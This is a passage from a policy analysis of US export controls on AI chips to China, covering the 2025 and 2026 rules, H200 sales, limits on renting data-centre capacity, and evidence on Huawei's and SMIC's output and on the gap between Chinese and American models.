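Huawei had obtained millions of dies through another company's orders, and the transistor-count test that BIS introduced in response could still allow a die with a TPP of 4,200. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements, and those chips may have been within the performance limits. But a company short of computing power can buy many small chips instead of a few large ones, and BIS had no reliable way to know what these designers' chips could do.

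The rule covers far more than this gap. A foundry can prove that a single 16-nanometre die for a television has fewer than 30 billion transistors, but that proof no longer counts if the designer is Chinese. Officials must now review licence applications for chips that nobody suspects of running AI models, which leaves them less time for the doubtful ones. The rule also gives Chinese designers a reason to move to SMIC. In the short run, their orders might compete with Huawei's for SMIC's limited advanced capacity, but they would also bring SMIC revenue and experience.

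The new rule also depends on knowing who owns the designer, which front companies are set up to hide. The January 2025 rule depended less on this because it relied on features of the chip that a foundry could measure. A Chinese company that hides its ownership behind a German firm could still use the transistor count, with the same limit of 30 billion as before. TSMC's checks on shareholders and shipping routes may uncover some of these arrangements, but a foundry cannot compel its customers' owners to identify themselves.

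BIS could have kept the count and lowered the limit to 10 billion for designers from the excluded countries. That would have stopped the die with a TPP of 4,200 and let through most chips for televisions and cars, but not the best phone processors. A lower limit for everyone without approved or authorised status would also have covered front companies in other countries, unless they qualified as authorised themselves. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

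## From limits on each chip to limits on quantity and access, 2025 and 2026

Limiting each chip's performance does not restrict how many chips a customer buys. Ten thousand permitted chips can do more work than a thousand forbidden ones, and a company that owns no chips can rent time on someone else's. From January 2025, US officials also began to limit the total computing power that a country or a company could obtain. TPP suited this purpose because the scores of different chips can be added together.

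### Allotments for countries

On 15 January 2025, the day before the foundry rule, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, to use its formal title, also added a control on the weights of trained AI models. For chips, it combined its worldwide licence requirement with three tiers of countries:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of AI chips |
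|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Almost no limit for companies based there |
| Second | Most others, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | 790 million TPP per country in total for 2025 to 2027 |
| Third | Macau and the countries in group D:5 | Presumption of denial |

A second-tier country's allotment was enough for about 50,000 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, or about 22,000 B200s, a faster chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Each faster chip used up more of the allotment, so the limit did not loosen as chips improved.

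Small orders did not count towards the allotment. A buyer in the second tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large cloud companies could also apply for a status that exempted them from the country allotments if they spread their chips across countries in set proportions. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and 750,000 in the first tier as a whole, with no more than 70,000 in any one second-tier country.

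The allotments capped what China could gain through a third country, whether by smuggling chips or renting access to them. A country with 50,000 chips could pass on no more than that, even if officials missed some diverted shipments. The exemption for small orders was the weak point. Thirty front companies, each buying 1,700 H100s a year, could have matched a country's three-year allotment in one year.

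The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2025) called the rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that BIS had written it without formal industry consultation. It also said BIS was simply incorrect to claim that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. Governments of second-tier countries also objected, including US military allies such as Poland. A country that needed more chips than its allotment would have had a reason to buy from Huawei, though in 2025 Huawei could hardly supply its customers in China.

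Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The Trump administration negotiated with individual governments instead. That month, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times what the rule would have allowed the country in three years.

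BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, and it kept a few provisions. According to Morrison Foerster, one of them is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

### The H20 reversal

The US government began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and promised in July to grant them. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked that promise to a trade agreement under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China chips much less capable than the best American ones would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

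In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications.

The Chinese government then discouraged the purchases. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied building any, and officials later pressed companies not to order the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the weeks before the April requirement.

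### The H200 rule of January 2026

After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in late 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200. The rule that BIS published on 15 January 2026 offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The manufacturers' specifications show how closely the limits fit:

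| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 has the same processor die as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but its memory is larger and faster. It reaches about three quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X does 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,307.4 × 16 = 20,918. That is 82 below the limit of 21,000, so BIS presumably set the limit to fit this chip.

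In 2022 BIS also took its limits from existing products, and Nvidia responded by designing chips to fit just under them. The new policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a later design for the Chinese market cannot qualify. Without that condition, a chip with only one of the B200's two dies could qualify, with a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second.

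The cap on quantity has the same effect. The report of American sales that accompanies each application sets the maximum:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to customers in the United States

Exporters calculate the cap separately for each product, from the date it first went on sale to the date of the application. If American customers have received a million H200s, or 15.8 billion TPP, Nvidia may export up to 7.9 billion TPP to China, or 500,000 chips. A chip with no American sales has a cap of zero.

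In this example, China could receive ten times the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allotted to India. The cap keeps China behind the United States in each approved product, but it rises with every American order. It should level off as American customers move to newer chips that the policy does not cover.

BIS also requires exporters to certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers who use the chips remotely. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale tests a sample from each shipment. The laboratory can confirm the chips' speed, memory and links, but BIS relies on the paperwork to learn who will use them.

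The policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a shipment from there straight to China still faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first, where the laboratory tests them. They also incur a 25 percent tariff there, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. An import tariff is probably easier to defend in court than a share of export revenue.

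### What China accepted

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion in licensed H200-generation chips to China, about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for that quarter.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast.

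The Chinese government had restricted imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. If all ten approved companies had bought 10,000 each that quarter, sales of $2.4 billion would imply a plausible price of $24,000 per chip. At that price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $14 billion, so most of them cannot have been part of the quarter's sales.

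US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the chips stored there had been shipped under American licences, the remaining obstacle was on the Chinese side. The cap would permit exports of 600,000 H200s only if American customers had received at least 1.2 million.

### Whether to sell older chips

Supporters of the sales argue that the revenue pays for American research and that each sale takes one from Huawei. They also expect Chinese programmers to stay with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Code tuned for CUDA must be changed to run on Huawei's chips, and moving a large training job means rewriting the code that most affects speed. If the best Chinese engineers do this work for Huawei, its software improves and becomes easier for others to adopt, including customers outside China.

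The case for selling American AI chips in China depends largely on whether Huawei can meet demand there. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, an H200 sold in China takes no revenue from it and adds to the country's total computing power. The Institute for Progress expected such a shortage in 2025. Once Huawei can make more chips than Chinese companies want to buy, American sales will start to reduce its revenue, and the case for them will become stronger.

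Dependence on American chips also requires buyers to trust the supply. The United States cut off H20 sales to China without warning in April 2025, which gives Chinese companies good reason to prepare their software for Huawei's chips even while they buy from Nvidia. The Chinese government can also limit imports to what Huawei cannot supply, so that Chinese AI companies get extra computing power and Huawei keeps its customers.

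Opponents of the sales care more about the total computing power than about the age of the chips. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have the same combined TPP as about 264,000 B200s. Using the older chips takes more electricity, networking and engineering, but a buyer can still train large models on them.

The other main argument against the sales concerns manufacturing capacity. TSMC makes the H200 and the B200 on closely related processes of its 5-nanometre family. Two H200s take about as much advanced silicon as one B200, which has two large dies, and they also need more memory:

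| | Two H200s | One B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Large processor dies | 2 | 2 |
| Stacks of HBM | 12 | 8 |
| Combined TPP | 31,648 | 36,000 |

While HBM and advanced packaging are scarce, making new H200s for China therefore reduces the supply of computing power to other customers by more than the chips' TPP suggests. BIS tried to prevent this with its certificate on foundry capacity, but the certificate is hard to check because officials would have to know which chips TSMC would have made if Nvidia had not ordered the H200s. As with the H20, this objection to the sales does not apply to finished chips. It will also weaken as Nvidia moves to a 3-nanometre process for its newest processors, although they will still compete with the H200 for memory.

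The evidence from 2026 favors withholding newly made H200s over selling them to China. The revenue was small, and Nvidia could probably have used the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for other customers. Huawei's sales did not depend much on whether the H200s arrived, because the Chinese government was protecting those sales. But the Chinese restrictions also kept the increase in China's computing power far below what the American cap might have allowed, so the policy's expected benefits and risks remain largely untested.

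### The data-centre limit of November 2026

Chinese companies could legally rent computing power in other countries because the limits on sales to China did not cover it. BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Nvidia had begun to limit such rentals itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. An operator with 100,000 chips could meet that condition and still rent nearly half of them to Chinese customers.

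The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is far stricter. It leaves the old advice partly in place and controls the hardware behind the service. Exporters need a licence once a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. Nvidia's published specifications give the following equivalents, counting only dense arithmetic where Nvidia states it:

| System | TPP | Number needed to reach 12 million |
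|---|---|---|
| One H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 |
| GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips | 2.9 million | 4.2 |
| GB300 NVL72, its successor | 4.3 million | 2.8 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, the newest rack | 10.1 to 14.4 million | About 1 |

The newest rack has a range because Nvidia gives separate 4-bit speeds for training and inference. The inference speed relies on a compression technique, and it is unclear whether that counts as dense arithmetic. At the higher figure, a Chinese customer that rents one full rack is over the limit.

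An operator at the limit can still train a capable model, but slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. With 758 H100s, the same work would take about five months. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips would take more than ten years to train a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

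BIS also had to decide what counts as one data centre. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest clusters have outgrown single sites, so companies such as Google are building networks to connect them across regions. A limit per building would have been easy to avoid, so the rule counts "linked" data centres together. These are facilities networked to share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole.

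Suppose an operator rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three sites, providing 4.7 million TPP per site. If the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million TPP and the rule applies; otherwise the operator stays under the limit. The supercomputer rules of 2006 took the opposite approach to clusters on ordinary networks.

Companies may respond by keeping their sites separate. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separate sites would be of little use to a customer training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results at every step. Inference is much easier to divide, since a server can answer one user's question without data from a server elsewhere. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of twenty unconnected operators and run its chatbot on all 14,000. The limit is therefore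 likely to restrict training more than inference, unless officials treat sites as linked when they share a customer.

If a data centre starts to serve Chinese companies above the limit after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already doing so before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Chips that never leave the United States appear to fall outside the rule, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries.

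BIS will review applications case by case. Combined with the January rule, this means a Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s it imports into China and for computing power it rents in Malaysia, but faces a presumption of denial if it wants to put its own H200s in a Malaysian data centre. One possible reason for the difference is that the cap on exports to China does not count chips sent elsewhere.

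The November rule also brought back a version of the country approach. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter reports the sale. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, but the rule sets no allotments. BIS therefore doesn't have to choose a number for every country, as it did under the AI Diffusion Rule, but governments cannot tell in advance how much diversion it will tolerate.

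John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). By then, members of Congress were working on two bills that would go further.

### The AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts

Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after the president's decision on the H200. As introduced, the bill would treat AI chips much like weapons. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing sales to China and certain other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to block them by passing a resolution. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way, partly because the president can veto the resolution. The power may matter more as a deterrent, since officials would have to defend each licence to congressional committees.

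The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, deals with chips after export. Within 180 days of the Act becoming law, his version would require AI chips to have a way to verify their location. It would also make exporters tell BIS about any sign of diversion.

One way to verify a location is to time a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

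greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets the answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot shorten this delay, so the test is hard to cheat unless someone extracts the key. The test does not show who is using the chip, however. A chip in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Shanghai were renting it.

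Neither the AI OVERWATCH Act nor the Chip Security Act was law as of 9 December 2026. Senator Jim Banks had the AI OVERWATCH Act added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The House text of 8 December contains both Acts and the MATCH Act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, with support from both parties.

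Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated text was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December, ahead of final votes in both chambers. An earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones. The Senate included it in its 2025 defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text. The two Acts of 2026 have already passed the negotiation stage at which the GAIN AI Act was dropped.

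## What the controls have done, by the evidence of 2026

Supporters of the new bills say the existing controls hold China back and should be tighter, while opponents say the controls mainly help Chinese suppliers. Analysts can't observe how China would have developed without the controls, but they can count the chips, wafers and memory that Chinese companies produce, and look for cases where a control affected one company or machine but not a similar one.

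### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei this year. They summarise a longer report by the research institute Epoch AI, which worked out Huawei's production largely from the memory available to it. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips:

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
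|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper DRAM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the 2024 stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, another Chinese company |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

To compare chips of different speeds, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, mainly by dividing their 8-bit arithmetic speed by the H100's. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to 23 million H100s. In computing power, Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of the confidence intervals. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes 80 percent of China's AI chips by computing power, so Chinese companies together would make the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s.

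China's output of AI chips is uncertain. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei plans up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including inventory. At two dies per chip, that would be only 800,000 chips at most. The Wall Street Journal reported a Huawei forecast of 1.5 million chips, the same as Epoch AI's median. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, aims for 500,000 chips this year, but Tom's Hardware notes that Cambricon needs HBM and competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. None of these differences is large enough to close the gap with Nvidia.

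Huawei's Ascend 950 does 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and Nvidia's B300 does 13,500 trillion, nearly seven times as many. At 8 bits, the 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a factor of seven amounts to about four years of progress, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind. Epoch AI expects the gap to widen to a factor of 17.5 next year, when Nvidia's newer chips are in full production.

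Huawei is more competitive in memory bandwidth. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes per second from memory, half as much as the B300, and Epoch AI assumes it also costs half as much, about $20,000. For work limited by memory, the two chips may therefore offer the same performance per dollar.

Huawei also compensates by connecting more chips. Its newest system is due to join 8,192 of them, with a combined peak performance equal to that of about 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks. But data must pass through several layers of shared links to reach distant chips, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much this slows the system.

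Satellite images provide a separate check. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the United States.

### SMIC's wafers and China's memory

SMIC no longer seems to be the main obstacle to Huawei's production. In 2025, SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But SMIC gets fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware, which also cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package. Similar processes take around three months at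 TSMC.

Huawei has adapted its designs to SMIC's yields by using smaller dies. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them from the stock that TSMC unknowingly supplied, while the 950 has two of about 400. To illustrate the effect of die size, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. If yield is e<sup>−AD</sup>, where A is die area and D is defect density, the same defect density gives a yield of 35 percent for a 400-square-millimetre die and 18 percent for one of 665. A wafer would then provide enough good dies for about 25 of the newer chips but only 7 of the older ones.

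On these assumptions, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table need about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6 percent of SMIC's forecast capacity. Even if the yield were a quarter as high, they would need less than 25 percent of that capacity. SMIC has other customers, but a shortage of wafers alone cannot explain why Huawei makes so few chips.

Memory is a better explanation. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. CXMT is forecast to expand from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

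Epoch AI divides that gap into two factors:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

As CXMT expands, memory will become less of a constraint and SMIC's older processes more of one. The forecast for 2028 depends heavily on Nvidia's plans, which are uncertain because Nvidia is also short of HBM. Epoch AI calculates that even in an optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers for HBM as in 2026, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

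CXMT's sales are a poor guide to its progress in HBM. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). The company's chief executive credited both higher production and higher DRAM prices during a worldwide shortage.

### Chinese equipment and the EUV effort

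Chinese toolmakers have gained most in machines that are easier to build, such as those for dry etching and deposition, where they held 11 and 7 percent of the world market in 2024. ChinaTalk judges their technology in both fields to be at or near what advanced chips require. That may overstate their technology in atomic layer deposition, where they sell almost nothing.

Lithography is much further behind. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. A new machine needs years of further trials after such a test begins.

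China also has a prototype EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed it early that year and that it produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. A commercial machine would also have to print thousands of wafers a day with very few errors. Epoch AI does not expect the Chinese effort to succeed until after 2030, which is consistent with CSET's 2021 forecast that it would take at least a decade.

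Until then, SMIC must use multiple patterning to improve its processes. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC's next process should be about 20 percent denser.

### Computing power from abroad

Chinese companies have a good deal of computing power from foreign-made chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart et al., 2026) reports that about 10 percent of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72 percent to the United States.

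China also rents chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that China's remote access to foreign data centres would amount to about one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about equal to China's AI chip production for the whole year. The 2027 forecast is probably now too high, because it dates from October, before the United States began to require licences for large rentals.

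Estimates of smuggling are far less certain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI thinks smuggled HBM may have been enough for about 150,000 Huawei chips in 2025 and 80,000 in 2026, but calls these figures highly speculative. Smuggling on that scale helps Huawei but does not bring it close to Nvidia.

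### The gap between Chinese and American models

The leading Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than one might expect from these chip figures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

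Other tests show longer gaps. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity, China's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had put that gap at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare for public ones.

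These gaps are weak evidence about chip controls. Since 2022, about seven times as much computing power has gone to the United States as to China. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and that China's computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. A Chinese developer with a seventh of an American rival's computing power would then catch up with the rival's present model after

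ln 7 / ln (3 × 2.5) = 0.97 years

or nearly twelve months. Most of the measured gaps are shorter, so something other than the chips in China must be helping.

Rented and stockpiled chips are one likely reason. A developer can also put most of its chips into a single model, so the national total is a poor guide to any one training run. Some developers also use chips more efficiently than others. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but they could not complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. The resulting models are therefore better evidence of access to Nvidia's chips than of Huawei's ability to replace them.

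Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also shortens the gap, though how much is disputed. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese site ifeng, notes that Moonshot credits its previous model's progress to new designs, and that K3.1 Pro improved further after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. This suggests that Moonshot does not depend entirely on distillation, though it may have kept data it collected earlier. The same commentary reports that Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models from late July until K3.1 Pro appeared in October. A shortage of chips or the new defences could explain this.

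Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed models by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though its developer, Amazon, faces no export controls on its chips. A company's skill and priorities can evidently matter as much as its access to hardware. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private.

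Evidence from 2027 should be more informative. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation as the three American sources that kept Chinese developers close to their American competitors, and reports that the US government and American AI companies moved against all three in November. If the gap widens in 2027, it will show how much Chinese developers relied on the three together, but it will not isolate the effect of chip controls.

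### Costs to American companies

After the October 2022 rule, Applied Materials expected to lose up to $2.5 billion in sales over the next year, and Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese purchases of machines for older processes made up for much of this. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue rose from 28 percent in its 2022 financial year to 37 percent in 2024, then fell to 30 percent in 2025. Some of these purchases were probably stockpiling, which leaves fewer sales for later years.

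Nvidia's losses are larger and more recent. Its sales in China, including Hong Kong, were $17 billion in the year to January 2025, but its current forecast includes no data-centre sales there. The $17 billion overstates the cost of American controls, because Nvidia has been able to sell most of its production elsewhere while AI chips are scarce, and because the Chinese government has also restricted imports of the H200.

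Investors expected the controls to be expensive for American suppliers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, examined suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value around the announcements, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell afterwards. The paper found no sign that they replaced these customers with others in the United States or allied countries. This is stronger evidence than a company's own forecast because it compares the affected suppliers with similar ones, but it covers a period before most of the AI boom.

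Lower sales might also reduce research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that losing the whole Chinese market would cost American chip companies $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut their research spending by $14 billion, or 24 percent. The research cut equals 18 percent of the lost sales, which is about the share of sales the industry normally spends on research.

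So far, research spending has risen. Nvidia spent $7.3 billion on research in the year to January 2023 and $12.9 billion two years later. Applied Materials' research spending rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $3.6 billion in 2025. These companies might have spent more with full access to China, but demand for AI chips has clearly affected their spending more than the controls have. The think tank's estimate is more relevant to periods of weak demand, or to companies that make ordinary chips and can't replace lost sales with AI demand.

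### Chinese retaliation in minerals

China refines most of the world's supply of several metals that electronics companies need, so it can impose export controls too. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its lithography rule, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS's rules on HBM and equipment, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium could reduce American output by $3.4 billion, which is small relative to the whole economy but serious for the companies that use these metals.

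Rare earths gave China more leverage. When it began to require licences for seven of them in April 2025, some car factories in other countries had to pause production because they lacked magnets. China was responding to American tariffs, so this damage should not be attributed to the chip controls. But rare-earth magnets were part of the trade agreement that Howard Lutnick linked to the return of the H20, which suggests that China used them to weaken a chip control.

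China went further in October 2025, soon after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. It claimed authority over some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule. It would individually review licence applications involving logic chips at 14 nanometres or below. In November, the two governments each agreed to suspend their measure for a year. China can therefore respond to a new American control by restricting rare earth supplies faster than other countries can open mines and refineries to replace them.

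### Did the controls slow China?

Comparing Huawei with Xiaomi comes close to a natural experiment. Both are Chinese companies that design processors for their own phones and own no leading-edge foundry. In 2020, TSMC made Huawei's best phone processor on its 5-nanometre process. American rules then cut Huawei off from TSMC, but Xiaomi was free to remain a customer. In 2025, TSMC made Xiaomi's phone processor at 3 nanometres.

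Huawei now relies on SMIC. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 138 million for the 5-nanometre process that Huawei used six years ago. Huawei reports a higher density for its phone chips, at 155 million in 2025, but that is only slightly above the 2020 level. TSMC's density has meanwhile grown by more than half.

The obvious difference between the two companies is that the United States stopped Huawei from using TSMC. Both are Chinese, so China's subsidies and general level of technology cannot explain their different results. SMIC was behind before the controls and might have stayed behind without them, but Huawei could then have ordered its AI chips from TSMC, as Nvidia does, instead of relying on SMIC.

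Memory provides similar evidence. Epoch AI thinks Huawei built the 950PR around slower memory because it could not get enough HBM. The older 910C has twice the 950PR's memory bandwidth, and a designer with free access to HBM would be unlikely to accept that reduction. The shortage is partly global, but Huawei also cannot legally buy HBM from any of the three leading suppliers.

The effect on China's total computing power is harder to establish. Before the October 2023 rule, China and the other affected countries accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If China had kept a similar share, it would have about twice the 10 percent that Epoch AI now attributes to it. But American technology companies increased their spending so much that China's share might have fallen even without controls.

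China's refusal of the H200 also complicates the argument. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two thirds of the total arithmetic speed of Huawei's production for 2026. The Chinese government chose to keep most of them out, so part of the shortage since then has been its own doing. It might have done the same without American controls, to protect Huawei. But for years before 2022 it let companies buy Nvidia's chips freely, and it restricted them only after the United States had shown that it could cut off the supply, which suggests that the controls influenced its decision.

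There is strong evidence that the controls slowed the manufacture of Chinese AI chips, moderate evidence that they limited China's total computing power, and weak evidence that they limited the quality of Chinese models.

### Did they speed up self-sufficiency?

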